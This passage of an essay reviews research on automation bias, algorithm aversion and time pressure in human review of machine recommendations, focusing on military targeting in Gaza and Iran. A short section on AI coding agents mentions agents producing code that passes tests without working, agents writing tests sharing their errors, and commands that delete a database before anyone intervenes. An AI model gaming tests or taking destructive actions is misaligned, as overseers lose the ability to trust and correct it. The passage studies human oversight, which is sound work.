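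A reviewer who has already seen the label "tank" may not start from the middle. If the total starts a distance *b* closer to "approve", the probability of rejecting a wrong recommendation becomes

P(reject) = (1 − exp(−2*v*(*a* − *b*)/*s*²)) / (1 − exp(−4*va*/*s*²))

The table shows the effect of a quarter-unit lean (*b* = 0.25), assuming that the evidence is equally strong for right and wrong recommendations.

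| Evidence required | Starting point | Wrong recommendations approved | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Midway | 12% | 12% |
| 0.5 | Midway | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | Leaning towards "approve" | 21% | 6% |
| 0.5 | Leaning towards "approve" | 54% | 10% |

Haste alone adds 15 percentage points to the rate of wrong approvals, and a lean toward approval alone adds 9. Together they add about 43, because the same lean takes a careful reviewer a quarter of the way to "approve" and a hasty one halfway. Rushing a review can therefore greatly increase the harm from a bias that would otherwise do little.

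The lean itself may be reasonable. In this model, a quarter-unit lean is the right starting point if the software is correct 62 percent of the time and the two kinds of error are equally bad. If the software is correct 90 percent of the time, the justified lean is about 1.1 units, which is past the careful reviewer's limit, so that reviewer should approve without looking. With the 100-to-1 ratio of harms used earlier, however, the reviewer should start on the "reject" side.

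Researchers developed the model for quick decisions about a single stimulus, so it fits a glance at a drone picture better than an investigation. It assumes that evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate. If the picture is too blurred to distinguish a tank from a lorry, looking at it for another minute adds almost nothing, but a phone call might settle the question.

### Experiments on time pressure

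The model predicts that hurried people will make more mistakes, but not whether they will rely more on a machine, because they could save time either by relying on it or by ignoring it. Experiments have found that time pressure increases reliance in some cases and reduces it in others.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found that people searching for targets in a simulated drone task relied more on an automated aid when they were under time pressure. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable. In related work, people who had plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people under time pressure followed it and did at least as well as it did. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time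 Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, found a smaller benefit when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people needed less help.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a similar result. The 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, they judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7 percent of 2-second trials and 14.8 percent of 10-second trials. The system's help raised their accuracy from about 63 to 78 percent on the 2-second trials and from about 68 to 80 percent on the 10-second trials.

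The participants would still have done much better by accepting every verdict. They were also not good at choosing when to switch, which seems to have depended more on how unsure they were than on whether the system was right. Those who had only guessed at first changed their answer on 30 percent of trials when the system was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure changed it on 6.7 percent of trials in both cases.

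It is less clear whether time pressure made participants accept more of the system's errors. On faces the system got wrong, its verdict reduced their accuracy by 44 percent after a 2-second look and by 31 percent after a 10-second look. But each viewing time included only two such faces, so the difference could be due to chance.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with more frequent AI errors. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, but they could take longer. The researchers measured over-reliance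 as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

In a second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without clocks. Some saw the AI's recommendation at the start, while others had to give their own answer before seeing it.

| | Over-reliance without time pressure | Over-reliance with time pressure | Seconds per alien without time pressure | Seconds per alien with time pressure |
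|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

Time pressure clearly increased over-reliance when people saw the recommendation first, but only marginally when they had to answer first. Accuracy fell by 3 points in both groups, compared with 15 points among people who had no AI. The recommendations were therefore more useful under time pressure, even though people were worse at resisting the bad ones. Some of the extra over-reliance may also have come from people making more mistakes of their own that happened to match the AI's.

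People who work faster also review more cases, so their errors per hour rise more than their error rate. At 76 seconds per alien, someone who sees the recommendation first reviews about 47 an hour and follows about 8 flawed recommendations. At 41 seconds, they review about 88 and follow about 21. An army that used faster review to strike more targets would see its errors increase in the same way.

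An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, did not find a significant increase in over-reliance under time pressure. It switched the clocks on and off every five minutes for the same people, and those who had worked under pressure kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared. Because of this carryover, experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure can underestimate its effect. If reviewers behave the same way, they may not return to careful review on a quiet day after a busy week.

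### Simulated military tasks

Experiments with military tasks are just as mixed. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, people accepted or rejected an aid's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people who had to match missiles to missions used the software more often as time ran short. But the way they solved the problem did not change significantly, so using a machine more does not always mean thinking less.

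Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Acting as drone operators, participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. Sometimes an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but reported that it had no effect on how often participants attacked.

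Many of the scenarios left little room for time pressure to affect decisions. Participants attacked in 96 percent of cases where an attack was clearly justified and in 2 percent of cases where it clearly was not. In the morally difficult cases, where an attack offered a military advantage but carried a high risk to civilians or infrastructure, they attacked 60 percent of the time. The results also do not separate good advice from bad, so they cannot show whether haste made anyone accept a wrong recommendation.

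Participants felt slightly less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 71 when they had 4 seconds and 73 when they had 15. The AI had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75 to 69. Both effects were small, and participants still felt largely responsible.

Writers on time pressure also cite a 2007 experiment on simulated targeting by Rovira and colleagues. The experiment varied the type and reliability of the automation but not the time available, so it is not evidence that haste increases reliance on automation.

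### Why the results differ

Reviews disagree about what some of the experiments found. Rieger and Manzey published two experiments in 2022 in which people searched X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as evidence that people rely less on automation under time pressure, while Salatino and colleagues cite them as evidence of the opposite. When the machine's advice came before the search, having less time reduced performance with or without the machine's help. When the advice came after the search, having less time reduced performance only for people without help. Both results concern overall performance, which can fall because people accept bad advice or because they reject good advice.

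The timing of the recommendation might explain part of the disagreement. A hurried reviewer has a reason to take the fastest option, which is to accept the recommendation if it comes first, or to keep their own answer if they have already reached one. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and others that fits this explanation. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less.

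The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the work people have to rush. Hua's participants had less time to look at the faces, but no less time to consider the verdict. Their own first answers were worse after a shorter look, so it made sense to give more weight to the system's. The pathologists described earlier also gave the AI's estimates somewhat more weight when they had only ten seconds per image. But Cao's study found no consistent increase in reliance when people had less time to look, so shorter viewing time cannot be the whole explanation.

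Extra time helps when there is more evidence left to examine. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), participants uncovered each X-ray bit by bit with a mouse. Their accuracy fell from 90.4 percent with 10 seconds to 83.7 percent with 5, mostly because they missed more of the forbidden objects. Extra seconds would have helped Hua's participants much less after the faces had disappeared.

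A reviewer of a target list usually sees the recommendation first and has to take time to check it. This is closest to the condition in which Swaroop's participants became most over-reliant, although their task, choosing medicine for aliens, was very different from choosing targets.

### Errors that reviewers rarely see

Reviewers with plenty of time can still miss errors because they seldom see one. If 1 percent of targets were wrong, the lone reviewer in the illustration above, with 86 seconds per target, would see a wrong one about every two and a half hours. At 0.1 percent, the reviewer would see one about every 24 hours of work.

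Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when tools appeared in half of the pictures, but 30 percent when they appeared in only 1 percent of them, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect.

No machine gave advice in that experiment, so trust in automation cannot explain the result. Similarly, as software improves and its wrong recommendations become rarer, a reviewer may get worse at spotting them even without trusting the software more.

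Researchers disagree about how much of the tendency to miss rare targets comes from careless button-pressing. Someone who has answered "nothing there" dozens of times may press the same button again just before noticing the target. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. An undo button might therefore help only when a reviewer notices the error just after answering.

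Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Researchers slipped known cancers into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where few scans show cancer, and radiologists missed 30 percent of them. When radiologists read the same scans in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. An army that tests its reviewers on lists full of deliberate errors may overestimate how many errors they catch in real work.

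Further experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people looking for rare things mainly become less willing to say they have found one, rather than less able to see it. They miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. This reluctance is partly sensible, because when few recommendations are wrong, most suspicions are mistaken. But reviewers may adjust to how rarely errors occur without allowing for how much harm each one does.

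### Steady machines and divided attention

Watching a machine that behaves consistently may also make people less vigilant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

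After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. The researchers called this complacency. The constant group included people with an unreliable system, so the result does not show that reliable machines make people careless. Variation may have kept people alert by repeatedly giving them reasons to check.

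The effect also depended on workload. When monitoring the system was their only task, people noticed its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. An officer who reviews targets while answering radio calls is in a worse position to notice errors than one who only reviews targets, even if both spend the same time on each file. Half-hour sessions cannot show whether an officer who only reviews targets would stay alert through a whole shift.

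Neither this experiment nor Wolfe's supports making a machine less reliable to keep reviewers alert. The machine would make more errors, and reviewers would have to catch nearly all of the additional ones to keep the final list from getting worse.

### Alerts and approval requests

Prescribing software in hospitals alerts doctors to possible allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts. Overriding an alert means rejecting the software's advice, so fatigue here leads to under-reliance.

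Many overrides are justified. For example, an alert may warn about a drug combination that a patient has taken safely for years. In a large American study of outpatient prescribing, reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. The override rate, like the agreement rate, is therefore a poor guide to how carefully people review.

The usual explanation for ignored alerts is that doctors see so many useless ones that they stop reading them. Ancker and colleagues examined this in 2017 using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders the more they received per visit, and repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further. They found no effect of workload in itself, and clinicians did not gradually lose interest in a newly introduced alert. Repetition seems to have worn clinicians down more than being busy did. This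 suggests that showing the reviewer of a target list the same weak warning on every file could be worse than showing none.

AI coding agents ask permission to run a command or change a file, and the developer has to approve before the work can continue. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. This agreement rate cannot show whether users were paying attention, and some of the 7 percent they refused may have been harmless actions that they wanted done another way.

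Doctors who override alerts and developers who approve commands are both choosing the option that lets them get on with their work. Fatigue may therefore push people towards whichever answer ends the interruption, rather than consistently towards trusting or distrusting the machine. When someone reviews a target list, that answer is usually approval if a rejection requires a written reason.

Many developers have stopped reviewing every action. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have stopped routinely checking every step and instead paid closer attention to the steps that looked wrong. That can be a better use of their time, but it doesn't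 help with a command that looks normal and deletes a database before anyone can interrupt.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. Besides reviewing the finished code, the developers set limits on the agent before it started, planned the work with it and watched it run. A restriction set in advance works even when the developer is tired, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a dangerous command.

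The developers found it hard to review code the agent had written, and they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Running a test is much faster than reading hundreds of lines, and it gives the developer evidence beyond the agent's own account of its work. But Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents that produced code that passed its tests but did not work. If the agent also wrote the tests, they could contain the same misunderstanding as the code and pass anyway.

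## Experiments on targeting decisions

People who show algorithm aversion reject advice that would have helped them, unlike doctors who have a practical reason to override a pointless alert. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015. Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a person.

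Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate and could then revise their own. They moved their guesses further towards the second estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people, even though the number was the same. But professionals in US national security gave an algorithm's advice less weight than members of the public did, and this made their forecasts less accurate.

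These findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. Someone reviewing targets might likewise trust new software too much until they saw it make an error, and too little afterwards.

To show algorithm aversion in targeting, an experiment needs machine advice that is better than the reviewer's alternative, since otherwise rejecting it may be sensible. It also needs a comparison group that gets the same advice from a person, because some people dislike advice from anyone. None of the targeting experiments clearly meets both conditions.

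### Friendly and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, and described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training.

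Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent at intermediate levels, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as slight aversion among novices, automation bias among people with a little knowledge, and better judgment among the well informed.

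The switching rates do not establish this, because they combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. People who switch often may be correcting mistakes that those who seldom switch keep by ignoring good advice. The top of the curve also probably represents very few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated right advice from wrong and used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians.

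Both figures understate how often wrong advice succeeded, because the totals seem to include trials with correct advice. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They correctly identified 77 percent of the aircraft in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

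The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little, and that identifying aircraft does not depend on that understanding. They suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may already have been harder to mislead when they arrived. Researchers could check by testing cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate.

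### Counting people who did not switch

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. However, they seem to have counted everyone who did not change their answer, including people whose first answer was already right.

The 3.9 and 45 percent figures for cadets are shares of 516 trials. If the advice was right in half of them, it was right in 258 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of those as aversion. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as they were during practice, the cadets already agreed with the advice in about 200 of the 258. Most of the apparent aversion was therefore probably agreement. Some of the rest may have been confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of AI, as Kahn and colleagues accept.

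Kahn and colleagues' comparison with human advisers is a better test of aversion, and they found none. Cadets and civilians were about as likely to switch after advice from the AI as from the analyst. The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's description, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if such descriptions were accurate. In the experiment, however, the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, and the cadets had no way to check the claim.

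### Strikes recommended by software or by analysts

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, studies a task closer to a target reviewer's work. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed intelligence about a target, supplied by either AI or human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations.

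*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers rather than software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The paper's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), calls the result strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

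This is the best evidence so far that military personnel can be warier of a machine than of a colleague, but it does not show that they catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose officers review 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. When they think analysts chose the targets, they reject 4 wrong ones and 6 valid ones. When they think software chose them, they reject 4 wrong ones and 16 valid ones. Approvals fall from 90 to 80, but all 10 extra rejections are valid targets, and the officers still approve 6 wrong ones. Approvals would have fallen by the same amount if the extra rejections had included those 6, which would have removed every error from the list.

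Approving fewer strikes may not strictly be aversion either. Officers who do not know how often the software is wrong have reason to demand more evidence from it, particularly when many civilians could die. Closing the gap is an improvement only if the extra detail helped officers recognise sound targets, since a detailed file can also make a wrong target more convincing.

Some details of the experiments are known only from a reader's comment on Schneier's post. According to the comment, only the second experiment included the explanatory data. If so, differences between the two groups of participants might account for part of the change. The reader also wrote that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. That would make the choice of reviewer important whether a human or a machine proposed the target. Shereshevsky himself describes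 the work as "a single study with clear limitations".

### Advice that was right half the time

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of reliance. Participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

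When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. The robot's appearance and manner mattered little. A machine that showed its answer in a text box persuaded people 65 percent of the time, and a talking humanoid 68 percent.

Participants could not have known that the advice was random, and they had some reason to expect a computer to remember symbols better than they did. The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time should switch whenever they disagree with an independent adviser that is right 90 percent of the time. Such an adviser would disagree with them about four times in the 12 rounds and a random one about six times, a difference few people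 would notice. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants never found out which of its answers were wrong.

The experiments show how easily people follow an unreliable machine when they cannot check it. Because there was no human adviser for comparison, the experiments cannot tell us whether people defer to machines in particular. Participants were more likely to keep their initial answers when they were more confident in them. In the laboratory, initial confidence averaged 66 out of 100 among those who kept their answers and 49 among those who changed them. People were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so the thought of killing civilians had some effect even in a memory game. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

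An Australian experiment had almost the opposite result. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. The trainees watched 20-second clips as if through the camera of a remotely operated gun. They were supposed to shoot a person who pulled out a rifle or handgun and spare one who pulled out a camera or phone. Some clips had correct labels like those image-recognition software produces, some had wrong labels and some had none. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the other 27 saw footage the researchers had darkened and blurred.

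The labels made no significant difference. With blurred footage, trainees made the right decision 72 percent of the time when the labels were wrong, 69 percent when they were right and 67 percent when there were none. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed, much as Dietvorst's participants did with the model. But ignoring the labels is good judgment rather than aversion when half of them are wrong.

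The study was also too small to show that labels have no effect. In the blurred round, 27 people made 12 decisions each, or about 108 for each type of label. With so few decisions, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

One clip showed an unarmed man with an unusually shaped camera. When he wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the researchers estimate from their model that trainees correctly chose not to shoot only 32 percent of the time with clear footage and 20 percent with blurred footage.

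Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trainees hesitated to fire. They report that, with clear footage, trainees were right 96 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 69 percent when they should have shot. The first figure cannot be right, given the camera results. The percentages make more sense if 96 percent of the decisions to hold fire were right and 69 percent of the shots were right. Nearly a third of the shots would then have hit someone who was unarmed. Trainees were also highly confident even when they were wrong, so a correct label would have helped only if they had believed it.

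### Advice after months of working together

Most of these participants had only just encountered the machine, but the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) first worked with either a robot or a human assistant during three months of command exercises. They then had to decide how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million. They could also choose one of three compromises in between.

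The assistant first recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answers. The robot and the human were equally persuasive, each changing the answers of just under half of the cadets they advised. The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again.

Since the dilemma had no right answer, neither change was a mistake. Some cadets may also have gone along with whatever the researchers seemed to want, and there was no control group that answered repeatedly without advice to show how often people change their minds anyway. Several cadets advised by the robot objected to taking moral advice from a machine, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot group as a whole followed its advice as often as the other group followed a human's. Asking officers whether they trust software may therefore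 be a poor way to predict how they will use it.

### Which bias dominates

| Experiment | Participants | Was there a right answer? | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Yes | Any switch after advice | Most switching among people with some background in AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes | Switches to wrong AI advice | Estimated 8% of cadets' trials with wrong advice, 18% of civilians' |
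| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Not part of the main result | Strikes approved | Fewer approvals on AI information, but no gap with fuller information |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 people | Yes | Reversals after random disagreement | 58% and 67% |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Yes | Right decisions with right, wrong or no labels | No significant difference |
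| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | No | Changes after moral advice | 48%, with no difference between robot and human |

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars too often assume, without evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's targets. His criticism has merit, because the experiments with military participants give little support to the idea that officers generally defer to machines more than to people. But they don't support the idea of a general aversion to machines either, since only the Israeli experiments found an aversion.

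Critics of military AI also point to factors other than automation bias. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that the hurried checks reported in Gaza came from automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. An officer under such pressure might distrust the software and approve its targets anyway. Experiments in which participants are free to reject recommendations cannot rule this out.

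Real cases do not settle the dispute. The Aegis system on the Vincennes could not identify aircraft types, so it could not have identified the plane as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless cite the case as an example of aversion because, they say, the crew rejected that identification.

Even strong aversion might not reduce the number of strikes. To illustrate how software changes the scale of targeting, Shereshevsky compares analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved all of the analysts' targets but only half of the AI system's, they would still approve more than 9,000 AI-generated targets a year.

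None of the experiments reproduces hours of real review under orders. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian sessions lasted about 20. No superior pressed the participants for more targets, and they faced no inquiry if they got one wrong. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) surveyed Americans on how much they blame drone operators for mistakes that kill civilians. Fear of blame could make a reviewer reject doubtful targets, or follow the machine to have an excuse.

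### What would make the results agree

Much of the disagreement may come from how well participants could judge for themselves, or thought they could. Holbrook's participants had nothing left to check once the symbol had vanished, and they followed random advice most of the time. Kahn's cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve. The Australian trainees believed, sometimes mistakenly, that they could see what the person was holding, and they ignored the labels.

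Knowing how the machine has performed should matter too. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews experiments in which people learned the right answer after each decision and reports that they were more willing to trust accurate machines than inaccurate ones. Reviewers of targets rarely get such feedback. They may trust poor software for months, then stop trusting it after one notorious strike, even if it has improved by then.

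These explanations are guesses, because the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate any one cause. A better experiment would have officers spend a full shift reviewing a long list of software-recommended targets, some of which the researchers knew were wrong. The software would be right about as often as real targeting software is. Some officers would believe analysts had produced the list, and others would assess the same targets without any recommendation. The researchers would also vary how much of the underlying intelligence officers could see, and whether a superior was pressing them for more approvals.

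Researchers could then compare detection rates and false rejection rates instead of counting switches or approvals. Algorithm aversion would show up as more false rejections when officers believed software had chosen the targets. Automation bias would show up as officers approving wrong targets they would have rejected without a recommendation. The same officer could show both biases by rejecting sound targets that looked odd and approving wrong ones that looked ordinary.

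## Target review in Gaza and Iran

Participants in most of the targeting experiments could reject any recommendation they doubted. Reviewers in a war have less freedom, because other people decide beforehand which data the software uses, how suspicious someone must look to count as a target, how many civilians a strike may kill, and how many targets must be ready by morning. If those decisions are bad enough, even an unbiased reviewer will approve bad strikes.

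Military personnel reviewed machine-generated target recommendations in Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and in the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. Neither government has published data on how well its reviewers performed, and most accounts of the reviews come from officers and officials who spoke anonymously.

### Lavender

*Lavender* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, described software of the same name that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, a figure that does not show how many were attacked.

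According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then allowed officers to use its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. Some of the people wrongly marked were police or civil defence workers, whose patterns of communication resembled those of militants. Others shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone.

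One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups had no women in these roles. That check can catch a woman using a phone that the software has attributed to a militant, but not a policeman or a man who was given his brother's phone. The officers were allowed to approve targets without checking further. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer who followed this procedure would have approved most of the wrong targets, so automation bias is at best a partial explanation.

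Spending only 20 seconds on each name was partly a staffing decision. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Thirty people could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in the same 26 days. Israel had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, although few of them would have had the training and security clearance for this work.

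Trust in the machine also played a part. One officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His concern about human judgment after the Hamas attack of 7 October was reasonable, but it supports using the software more than it supports skipping human review of its recommendations.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

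Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool. The tool started from known members of a group, ranked other people by how closely they resembled those members, and applied a threshold. The talk supports the claim that Israel had such software but provides no evidence of how officers used it after October 2023, so the figures of 37,000 people, 10 percent error and 20 seconds still rest on Abraham's unnamed sources.

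### The limits commanders chose

Abraham's sources said the number of people Lavender marked depended on where the army set the threshold. A broader definition of a Hamas member led the software to suggest more police and civil defence workers. On days with too few targets, officers accepted lower scores. Lowering the threshold makes review harder because there are more names to check and the added names are more likely to be wrong.

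Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. The officers told Abraham that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Later reporting treated these limits as more important than the software. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached ten.

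This finding is better supported than the figures for Lavender. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces continued to follow the law.

The limit on civilian deaths per strike can matter more than the quality of the review. Suppose software marks 100 men, 10 of them wrongly, and the army plans to bomb each at home, killing two other people each time. A reviewer who catches every wrong name saves 30 people. The other 90 strikes still kill 180 civilians, which the rules permit, and would kill 1,800 at the permitted maximum of 20 per strike.

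The number of targets also rose. By the Israeli military's figures, it struck about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it struck between 5,000 and 6,000, or roughly 110 a day. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites an analysis by the monitoring group Airwars, which found that more sites were attacked in the opening days of the campaign against Iran than at the start of the war in Gaza.

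### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported within two weeks that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces had been attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval base on the same block and had targeted the school by mistake.

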